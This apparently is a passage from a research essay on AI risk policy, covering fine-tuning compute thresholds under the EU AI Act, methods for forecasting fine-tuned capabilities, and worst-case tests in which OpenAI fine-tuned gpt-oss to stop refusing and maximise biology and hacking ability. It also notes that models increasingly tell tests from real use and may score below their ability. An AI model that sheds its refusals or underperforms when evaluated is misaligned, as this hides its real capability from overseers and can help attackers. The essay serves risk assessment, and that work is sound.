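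The survey is consistent with the claim that a small amount of fine-tuning can only elicit existing abilities, since many of the methods it covers plausibly drew on abilities the models already had, or added a tool. But it undermines the practical use of that claim, because someone assessing risk can't treat a model as unchanged just because its fine-tuning used little compute.

The evidence against the claim itself comes from experiments that teach models new knowledge. EntiGraph, for example, taught a model much of the content of a small library with about 0.003% of a typical pretraining budget. That is far below any proposed cut-off, and the model could hardly have known most of the library's details beforehand.

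Fine-tuning with a low compute ratio can teach a model a lot about one subject because the ratio's denominator includes pretraining on every subject. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. If 0.1% of that text concerned a particular branch of chemistry, the model read 15 billion tokens about it. Fine-tuning on 150 billion tokens of the same chemistry would have a compute ratio of only 1%, but it would give the model ten times as many tokens on the subject as pretraining did. The other 99.9% of the pretraining text lowers the ratio without making the chemistry any harder to learn, and someone who wants one dangerous ability cares only about the subject it requires.

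### Counting the same model in different ways

The same 7-billion-parameter model shows how much the ratio depends on what counts as fine-tuning compute. Its pretraining took $6.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. A third of that, $2.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, is enough to train on another 5 trillion tokens and would cost roughly $360,000 at the prices used earlier. If the company fine-tuning the model had no estimate of the original compute, its limit would be the fallback of $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, or 5.3% of the model's pretraining compute.

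Suppose the company starts with distillation. It collects 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, 4 billion tokens in all, from a teacher that uses 40 billion parameters per token and was itself pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Depending on what one counts, the fine-tuning took:

| What the total includes | FLOP | Share of the student's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the solutions | $1.7\times10^{20}$ | 0.03% |
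| The above, plus writing the solutions | $4.9\times10^{20}$ | 0.08% |
| The above, plus pretraining the teacher | $3.6\times10^{24}$ | 570% |

This kind of training can bring very large gains, as DeepSeek's distilled models showed, yet it would count as one of the smallest modifications if judged by the first row.

The European Commission has good reason to leave the teacher's training out of the count, since one teacher can serve thousands of students and its developer would have trained it anyway. If the full amount counted toward each student, almost every distilled model would qualify as a new model. But the ratio then doesn't reflect the teacher's quality, which matters most for the result. A student fine-tuned at the same 0.03% ratio on a weak teacher's answers might gain nothing.

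Whether the computation used to write the solutions counts depends on the model. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts the computation used to generate training data, including samples that the company later discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. For other models, it counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. If another company generates the solutions and publishes them, the computation doesn't count in either case, although the student learns the same from them.

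Now suppose the company continues with reinforcement learning on hard problems. The model writes 2 trillion tokens of attempts. On nine-tenths of the problems, every attempt in the group fails, so those groups give no signal and the company drops them before the update. Only 200 billion tokens contribute to training:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{writing all the attempts:}\quad & 2\times(7\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{12})=2.8\times10^{22},\\
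\text{updating on the useful ones:}\quad & 6\times(7\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{11})=8.4\times10^{21}.
\end{aligned}$$

The updates alone use 1.3% as much compute as pretraining. Including the attempts raises the total to 5.8%, just above the fallback limit of 5.3%. A company relying on the fallback would therefore become a provider only if the attempts are counted.

The guidelines don't list reinforcement-learning attempts as either counted or excluded. For a model with systemic risk, the rule about discarded samples suggests that all the attempts count. For this smaller model, the narrower wording about parameter updates could leave out the failed groups. The guidelines do exclude the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. Such ambiguity may be one reason why artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* finds that, even with the one-third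 threshold, it is still uncertain when a modifier becomes a provider in practice.

Even if regulators settled what to count, the total would be a poor measure of learning. In this example, the failed groups used most of the compute, and the model learned nothing from them. A more skilful company would have picked problems that the model sometimes solved. The model could then have learned more from a tenth as many attempts, and the ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute would have been lower.

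### Larger budgets in practice

The less-than-1% figure in Davidson and colleagues' survey describes methods from 2023 and earlier, apart from large continued-pretraining runs such as Codex's. Reinforcement learning has since made long runs after pretraining more common. For example, the extra run for the larger Olmo 3 model took 12% as many chip-days as its initial pretraining.

Small models can reach high ratios very cheaply. NVIDIA's long reinforcement-learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 16,000 chip-hours, or $32,000. The Commission's guidelines explain how to convert chip time into FLOP, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. For a chip with the peak speed in one of the Commission's examples, $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations per second, the run would come to

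$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times(9.89\times10^{14})\times U\approx5.7\times10^{22}\times U,$$

where $U$ is the share achieved. Another of the Commission's examples is a model of about the same size trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Compared with that, NVIDIA's run would have a ratio of about 17% if the chips achieved half their peak speed and 3% if they achieved a tenth. Chips usually work well below their peak while a model is writing text, so the lower end is more likely. The same caution applies to the 12% for Olmo 3, which compares chip time and not operations.

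These budgets make a single cut-off harder to interpret. Fine-tuning that uses 10% as much compute as pretraining might be continued pretraining on a new subject, which adds a great deal of material the model has never seen, or reinforcement learning in which most of the compute goes into generating attempts. Larger budgets also raise the European limit, because its denominator includes the original developer's fine-tuning. A developer that doubles a model's total compute through reinforcement learning also doubles the compute an outsider may add before becoming a provider.

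### Uses for the ratio

Training compute is still one of the few facts about a model that a regulator can obtain early and check, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk and outsiders can verify it. Fine-tuning compute has the same advantages for deciding who should report what they have done.

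The one-third rule makes most sense in that role. A company that has trained a model on trillions of new tokens knows things about that data that the original developer doesn't, so it is reasonable to require the company to document the data, whether or not the training taught the model anything new. High cut-offs also spare small organisations from this duty. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of the compute for a model at $10^{26}$ operations would cost over $15 million, which few outsiders could pay.

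The figure is approximate even for this purpose. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. If the numerator and denominator were off by up to that much in opposite directions, a reported ratio of one third could correspond to a true ratio anywhere from 18% to 62%.

A high ratio is more informative about capability than a low one. If a modification used a third of the original compute, nobody should rely on tests of the original model, even though some such modifications change little. A low ratio doesn't show that the old tests still apply, since training on a good teacher model's answers can greatly change a model's scores with only 0.03% of the original compute. A regulator could therefore require new tests when the ratio is high, but shouldn't waive them because it is low.

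The alternative is to test the modified model directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this. One compares the original and modified models' capabilities across a range of tasks, and the other compares their answers to individual questions. Both take more time and money than adding up FLOP. The study treats fine-tuning compute and the amount of data as cheaper proxies, and recommends experiments to establish how well such measures predict changes in behaviour. The cases above suggest that compute would predict these changes better within one method and one kind of data than across all fine-tuning, because the effect of a FLOP differs so much between distillation, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

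## Can a developer predict before release what fine-tuning will reach?

A developer can test a modified model directly only once it exists. Before release, the developer can look for signs in the base model of what fine-tuning could bring out, extrapolate from small or early training runs, or fine-tune the model as hard as possible, as an attacker would.

### Signs in the base model

The cheapest indicator is the next-token loss, which developers record during pretraining anyway. Across models of very different sizes it is a good guide, because larger models have a lower loss and usually do better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether it also works among models of the same size. They continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, varying the training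 objective, the mix of sources and the filtering. They then fine-tuned all 50 versions on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked whether an indicator had picked the model that turned out better:

| Indicator | Common-sense reasoning | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Loss on filling in missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
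| Prompted score on questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model with the lower next-token loss was usually the worse one to fine-tune. This is probably because the 50 models were not all trained on the same objective. Some were trained to fill in missing passages, which probably hurt their next-token predictions but, according to earlier work that Zeng and colleagues cite, helps with fine-tuning. The result may therefore be less extreme among models that share the usual objective. Still, Han and colleagues varied only the weight decay and also found that the base model with the lowest loss was not always the one that adapted best to fine-tuning.

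The combined classifier still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. It did little better than chance on the fifth of pairs with the closest results, and was right about 90% of the time on the fifth that were furthest apart. A developer would have had to fine-tune the seven or eight models it ranked highest to be sure of including the best one. That could save a company a lot of computation, but a ranking doesn't predict what score a model will reach, so even the model ranked last of 50 could be dangerous.

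*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) predicts scores using about 100 public models, without training new ones. A few numbers summarise how these models differ in ability, and model families vary only in how efficiently they turn training computation into those abilities. Scores on more complex tasks follow an S-shaped curve, so some abilities that seem to appear suddenly can be predicted from small models. Ruan also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests.

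The same approach predicts how much a model will gain from reasoning step by step, or from answering several times and keeping the most common answer. These techniques don't change the model's weights, so the predictions don't cover what another company's training run could add. Training on a single subject can also make a particular score hard to predict from general ability. Minerva 8B outscored the far larger PaLM 540B in competition mathematics, which would have been hard to foresee from PaLM 8B's results on other tests.

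### Extrapolating from small runs

Small fine-tuning runs give more direct evidence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses them to study abilities that seem to appear suddenly. On some tests, models score no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and then they improve steadily. Snell and colleagues wanted to locate that threshold using only models that had not yet reached it.

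They found that fine-tuning on the task moves the threshold, so that weaker models begin to succeed, and that more examples move it further. If $L$ is a model's pretraining loss and $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples, their formula is

$$\text{score}=g+s\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big),\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+c.$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $E(D)$ is the threshold, and $s$ is how fast the score rises past it. The other letters are fitted constants. Suppose models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.0 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 1.9 after 1,000 and at 1.8 after 100. Extending the pattern to ten examples, which fit in an ordinary prompt, gives 1.7. A developer would then expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning once a larger model's loss falls below 1.7.

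The team fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models saved at different points in pretraining, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the formula could predict the threshold for models with 4.3 times the pretraining computation of those used for fitting. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K and only about twice on the other two benchmarks.

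The team counted any error below 0.1 as a success, which is generous because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in model size. They also applied the method to a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. The predicted threshold was just 0.15 below that model's loss, but reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking that prediction would require training a model of that size.

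Snell and colleagues predict what a larger model will do when prompted, whereas a developer releasing weights needs to know what the same model will do after more training. Their intermediate results still help with this. Models that scored at chance when prompted rose above it after fine-tuning, so a chance-level score before release doesn't show that fine-tuned versions will also score at chance. Models of different sizes also did about equally well after fine-tuning if their pretraining loss was the same. This is consistent with what Zeng and colleagues found, because the OpenLLaMA models shared an objective and pretraining text. Pretraining loss seems to predict fine-tuned performance well among models that share both, but poorly when the objective changes.

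In principle, a developer could also use the formula in reverse, to estimate how many examples a weak model would need before it began to learn a task, though Snell and colleagues didn't test this. The estimate would show only where improvement starts, not the highest score the model could reach.

### Predicting one run from its first steps

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict the final score of an individual fine-tuning run. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA more than 1,300 times, using different datasets and settings, and tested each model on MMLU. To predict the score of a new run, their method first calculates 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much of it is repeated. It then trains the model for 100 steps and records ten more measurements, including how steadily the loss falls. A model made of many small decision trees turns these 24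 numbers into a predicted score.

On 370 runs kept aside for testing, the method's typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score. Extending the early loss curve gave a typical error of 7.43 points. The method was less accurate for two other models, whose predictors were trained on only 400 or 450 runs each. The error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B. A predictor trained on one model doesn't work reliably on a very different one, so a developer might need to do a new set of runs for each model it plans to release.

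Many of the runs scored poorly. The average predicted score was about 45%, and one run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Luo and colleagues raised that run's score to 48.7% by lowering the learning rate, adjusting the optimiser, and removing near-duplicates and outliers from the data. TuneAhead can predict the result of either version, but it doesn't search for the best one, so it doesn't find the pretraining ceiling, which is the best result over all datasets and settings that fit the budget.

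Its errors also matter most at the top of the range. Luo and colleagues tested it as a filter for deciding which runs were worth completing. It kept 96% of the runs that actually scored above 50%, but only 84% of those that scored above 70%, which made up just 2.9% of all runs. A company that misses one good run can try another, but a high-scoring run missed in a safety test could be the one that shows the model is dangerous.

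A companion paper examines how accurate such predictions could ever be. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the expected squared error into two parts. After someone has observed an amount of training $c$, it is roughly

$$\text{error}(c)\approx \varepsilon_0+K\,c^{-\alpha}.$$

Observing more of the run does not remove $\varepsilon_0$. The second part shrinks as the run continues, but no faster than a power of $c$ under the paper's assumptions about the later, stable phase of training. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the developer must observe four times as much of the run to halve the second part. This is a favourable case, because the developer knows which data and settings the run will use.

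### A reinforcement-learning curve with an upper limit

For reinforcement learning, a fitted formula can include an explicit limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how scores rise during such training. They started from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Their measure was the average success rate on 1,000 math problems held back from the training collection, with 16 attempts at each. After an amount of training $C$, it followed

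$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the limit the score approaches as training continues. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of training that produces half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the team's final recipe, the fitted values were 0.61 for $A$ (61% of attempts correct), 2,542 chip-hours for $C_{\text{mid}}$, and 1.92 for $B$.

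Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest experiment, then trained for another 50,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave limits within about 0.015 of one another, so the team adopted an error margin of 0.02.

Doubling the training was an easier test than it sounds, because the curve was already nearly flat. With the values fitted to the largest run ($A=0.645$, $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$ and $B=1.70$), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 chip-hours and would make 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 points to the model's score. Predicting a long plateau from the steep part of the curve would be harder.

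It is tempting to read $A$ as a measured pretraining ceiling. But Khatri and colleagues define it for a fixed model and fixed training data, and it also changed with the training recipe:

| Model and recipe | Fitted limit $A$ |
|---|---|
| 8B, earlier recipe | 0.52 |
| 8B, earlier recipe with a more precise final layer | 0.61 |
| 8B, final recipe | 0.610 |
| 8B, final recipe with longer answers | 0.645 |
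| 8B, final recipe with larger batches | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout, final recipe | 0.710 |

The base model matters. Under the final recipe, the larger Scout model reached a limit 10 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But with the earlier recipe, calculating the final layer at higher precision raised the limit by 9 points without changing the starting model or its data. A team that didn't know about this fix could have reported a limit of 0.52 with an error margin of 0.02. That margin covers random variation between runs of the same recipe and doesn't account for improvements to the recipe.

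Comparing recipes by their early results can also mislead. Larger batches and longer answers both slowed the model's learning at first but led to a higher limit, so choosing the recipe that learned fastest in a short trial would have selected the one with the lower limit.

### Whether the curve levels off at all

The estimated limit also depends on which formula is fitted to the scores. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the scores from their largest run. Starting the fit at 1,500 chip-hours gave a limit of 1.0, or every problem solved, while starting at 5,000 gave 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases and predicted the rest of the run much better, which is why they prefer it.

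Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no limit at all:

$$R(C)=R_0+b\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

The constants $b$ and $C_{\text{ref}}$ are fitted, and every doubling of training adds the same number of points. To see why the two are hard to tell apart, take the S-shaped curve with $B=1.92$ and draw a straight line that matches its height and slope at the midpoint. As shares of the S-shaped curve's total gain, they give:

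| Training, relative to $C_{\text{mid}}$ | S-shaped curve | Formula without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 21% | 17% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 79% | 83% |
| 4 times | 93% | 117% |
| 8 times | 98% | 150% |

Between half and twice the midpoint, the two formulas never differ by more than about 4 points, so both could fit a few noisy test scores from that range. The gap grows quickly with more training. Someone who stops training early could therefore choose either formula, and that choice would determine whether they conclude that a ceiling exists.

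Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and then continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a limit, while a model trained on mathematics and some code levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

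Khatri and colleagues tested their formula mainly on problems from the same collection as the training data. Cheng and colleagues found that predictions held up well on mathematics and on the average over all tests, but were less reliable on coding and planning. A developer worried about hacking would be relying on predictions for these less reliable kinds of task.

### Training the dangerous version in-house

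Instead of forecasting, a developer can also try to build the most dangerous version itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to maximise its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

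OpenAI did not test self-improvement, the third category in its risk framework, because it judged that gpt-oss was far from the threshold for concern and that further training was unlikely to help much.

The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. Much of its improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

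The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. It led DeepSeek-R1-0528 by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests, even when that model could browse the web, but it only matched Moonshot's Kimi K2 on one of OpenAI's tests. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the extra training.

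In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of drawing out ability added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software but would risk detection on a live system.

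Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Only gpt-oss received the extra training, so the comparison with other open-weight models was not quite even. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the other models could do, so gpt-oss may add even less risk than it appears to. But they also warn against judging a release only by comparison with models already available, because a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

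The study is weaker as an estimate of what gpt-oss could reach. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used little training data and simple tools, and did no further pretraining. An attacker could, for example, train the model on the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining text. Wallace and colleagues give one reason to expect no easy gain from this: OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model, yet the two did about equally well in biology. But halving the data is much milder than removing a subject, so this doesn't show what adding back the missing material would do.

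The cybersecurity result has not carried over to stronger models. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking challenges did little to fix. A year later, Cognition's reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which included security tasks, greatly raised the model's hacking scores. K3 may have had fewer of those general weaknesses. Developers therefore have to repeat a worst-case test for each new base model, even if the training method stays the same.

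Moonshot also ran a kind of worst-case test by measuring the version of K3.1 Pro trained with cyberattack material. The result shows what the company could reach with its own data and methods, but not what an outsider could reach by fine-tuning the published weights with different data and methods.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A worst-case test finds the best score among the procedures that the testers tried. If $\mathcal{P}$ is that set and every procedure in it fits the budget $B$, then

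$$\max_{F\in\mathcal{P}}\mathrm{score}_T\big(F(\theta_0)\big)\;\leq\;S^*(\theta_0,T,B),$$

where $S^*$ is the pretraining ceiling as defined earlier. The test gives the left-hand side, but a claim that the model is safe to release needs an upper limit on the right-hand side. A successful attack in the laboratory can prove that a model is dangerous. A failed one shows only that these testers, with this data and these methods, didn't get there.

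Forecasts don't avoid this problem, because they also depend on the training procedures that researchers have tried. Each requires the developer to know a good deal about the future fine-tuning:

| Method | What it predicts | Accuracy and range tested | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Which of two models will do better | About 75% of pairs, at one model size | The task |
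| Snell and colleagues | When larger models will gain an ability | 1.9 to 4.3 times the pretraining computation | The task, with training examples |
| Luo and colleagues (TuneAhead) | The final score of one run | 95% within 3 points, for one base model | The exact dataset and settings |
| Khatri and colleagues | Later scores in the same run | About 2 times the training | The recipe, the data and the scores so far |

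A company planning its own training knows the task, dataset, settings and recipe. A developer trying to anticipate an attacker might know the task but can only guess the rest. Excess description length has the same drawback, because it describes a training run that has already happened.

OpenAI's result is still some evidence, because the company used its strongest internal reinforcement-learning methods, which few outsiders could have matched in 2025. But the test covered only methods available at release, and attackers may later have better ones.

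None of these tests covers improvements that may become available to outsiders after release. A stronger teacher model may appear, as DeepSeek-R1 did for Qwen2.5-32B. Someone may find a training fix as simple and effective as the more precise final layer. Better software for running agents can also raise scores without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues used only a basic set-up, but they cite several studies in which splitting hacking tasks among cooperating agents improved results.

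With enough time and money, a developer could test some other changes now, such as continuing pretraining on the filtered material, adding parameters to the network, or having several teams modify the model one after another. But it can't test a future teacher model until that teacher exists. By then the older model's weights will already be public, so the results can only inform later releases and help others prepare.

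## Could a pretraining ceiling put a bound on growth after release?

A developer could defend publishing a model's weights much more easily if it could show that nobody will ever fine-tune the model to a dangerous level. A pretraining ceiling seems to offer such a guarantee, through an argument with five premises:

1. At every fine-tuning budget, the base model has a ceiling on the dangerous task.
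2. The developer can estimate that ceiling before release.
3. The budgets of everyone who later fine-tunes the model have a known limit.
4. Stronger teachers, new data and new tools will add little.
5. Training methods will not improve greatly.

If all of this is true, the developer only has to check that the ceiling at the largest budget lies below the danger level.

### How well the premises hold up

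For any compute budget, there is a highest score that further training can reach, since a test with 200 problems, for example, has only 201 possible scores. That ceiling need not be low. The best evidence for a low one comes from filtered pretraining, where O'Brien and colleagues found that models still lagged after fine-tuning with about 0.06% of their pretraining compute. But when continued pretraining used 2% to 33% of the original pretraining compute, it at least doubled the main scores of every Codex, Minerva and Llemma model.

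Estimating the ceiling is harder, because a worst-case test shows only what one team achieved. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) quotes him in arguing that developers should define the attackers they have in mind before they test.

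Tse and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that simulated tampering, including malicious fine-tuning, gives "tighter upper bounds" on what outsiders could extract. That wording is misleading, because even a very thorough attack gives only a lower bound. They also warn, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently in a test may score below its real ability.

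For attackers' budgets, Zhang provides some history. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. Zhang sorts attackers into five bands and places typical AI costs in them:

| Budget | What it could pay for |
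|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Access to a leading model through its interface |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Heavy use of such an interface |
| $50,000 to $1 million | A dedicated set of chips for fine-tuning open-weight models |
| $1 million to $10 million | Malicious fine-tuning on a large scale |
| Over $10 million | Pretraining a leading model |

He calls the top band preliminary because it is based on few cases. But attackers can also download versions that wealthier groups have trained, so the relevant budget is that of the richest group willing to publish its version. That may be an ordinary company that wants a better programming assistant.

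The assumption that outside help will add little is the weakest of the five. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B, which came out before R1, and access to a Python interpreter greatly improved Code Llama's MATH scores. A search tool can also supply much of what a developer filtered out of pretraining.

Training methods also improve. In Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, computing one layer at higher numerical precision raised the apparent limit by 9 points. A pretraining ceiling covers every procedure that fits the budget, so a better method shows that earlier estimates were too low rather than raising the ceiling itself. A developer who wants to use a ceiling for forecasting therefore has to limit the claim to methods known by a certain date.

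### How soon stronger teachers appear

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how closely open models follow closed ones. He used a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. For each major open-weight model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

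| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, but its lag had grown from 64 to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

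If this pattern continues, a teacher as good as today's best closed model will probably be available for download within two to six months. Outsiders can already train on a closed model's answers, but they can remove the teacher's refusals first only if its weights are open. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists 18 between February 2023 and August 2026, with no gap longer than six months, although not every one was the strongest of its time.

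How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what the test measures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models on hacking. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a network, it matched models released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind on a wider set of tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six to twelve month lag until Kimi K3 was released.

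These comparisons may understate what open models can do after further training. AISI made no special effort to improve the models' performance and says its setup probably underestimates their maximum slightly. Further training can make a large difference, as Cognition's reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 showed.

### A bound with conditions attached

The claim that survives is narrower. For a date $t$, let $\mathcal{F}_t(B_t)$ be all the fine-tuning procedures that people know by then and can carry out with the computation, data, teachers and tools available to them. The highest score anyone could reach by that date is

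$$S_t=\max_{F\in\mathcal{F}_t(B_t)}\mathrm{score}_T\big(F(\theta_0)\big).$$

Because chips get cheaper and published teacher models remain available, $S_t$ can rise over time but should rarely fall. A developer can try to show that $S_t$ will stay below some level until a stated date.

An invented model has 40 billion parameters and was pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, which took $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, costing about $10 million at the prices used earlier. The test is a set of 200 hacking problems, also invented, with a terminal and one attempt at each. The model scores 20% before fine-tuning, the best teacher model available for download scores 60%, and the developer considers 70% dangerous.

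Before release, the developer fine-tunes the model as well as it can on each of four budgets. The model's best scores are 36% for $1,000, 40% for $10,000, 44% for $100,000 and 48% for $1 million. Each tenfold increase in budget adds 4 points, so extending the trend gives 52% for $10 million.

| Actor | Budget | Compute ratio | Expected score at release | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
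| Hobbyist | $1,000 | 0.01% | 36% | Measured in many runs |
| Company | $1 million | 10% | 48% | Measured in one large run |
| State-backed laboratory | $10 million | 100% | 52% | Assumed, by extending the trend |

The budgets are also assumptions, based on Zhang's bands, and the ratios hold only if the whole budget is spent on training at those prices. The two measured scores are the best this developer achieved, so another team might do better. The laboratory's score is the least certain, but it also depends least on the release, because with a ratio of 100% the laboratory could pretrain a model of the same size from scratch.

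Allowing a margin of 8 points for error, the developer might claim, "Nobody will get this model above 60% on this test in the next two months with one attempt per problem, a terminal, up to $10 million of computing at today's prices, and the teachers and methods available today." The margin is a judgement. The claim covers only two months, the shortest lag in Raschka's list, because a much better teacher might be available to everyone after that.

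To predict the effect of a better teacher, the developer needs to estimate how much of the gap to its teacher a student closes. Taking 26.7% as the starting AIME score, the three Qwen2.5-32B students described earlier that were trained on 1,000 to 17,000 examples each closed 69% to 71% of the gap, although their teachers' scores ranged from 50.0% to 79.8%. The student trained on 800,000 examples closed 86%. AIME has only 30 problems, so this pattern is rough, and it may not hold for hacking.

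In the invented case, the three actors close 40%, 70% and 80% of the gap. Suppose a new teacher that scores 80% becomes available for download and these shares stay the same. The company would then reach

$$20+0.7\times(80-20)=62\%.$$

Suppose also that cheaper chips and better methods let every dollar achieve ten times as much. By the developer's trend, that closes another tenth of the gap for each actor:

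| Actor | At release | Each dollar achieves ten times as much | Better teacher | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Company | 48% | 52% | 62% | 68% |
| State-backed laboratory | 52% | 56% | 68% | 74% |

The better teacher alone breaks the 60% bound for both the company and the laboratory, while the cheaper training alone doesn't. With both changes, the laboratory passes the danger level, and the company comes so close that, given the uncertainty in the estimate, it may pass it too. If the company publishes its model, the hobbyist can get the company's score by downloading it.

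The limit of one attempt per problem also weakens as models become cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At that price, $85 would pay for 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt had a 1 in 50 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be about 76%.

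A developer can make its bound last longer by testing with a stronger teacher than attackers can download. If a closed model scores 80%, and its provider allows the developer to train on its answers, the developer can measure the company's 62% before release. The bound would then cover open teachers that score up to 80%, and on Raschka's figures, open teachers that strong might take two to six months to appear.

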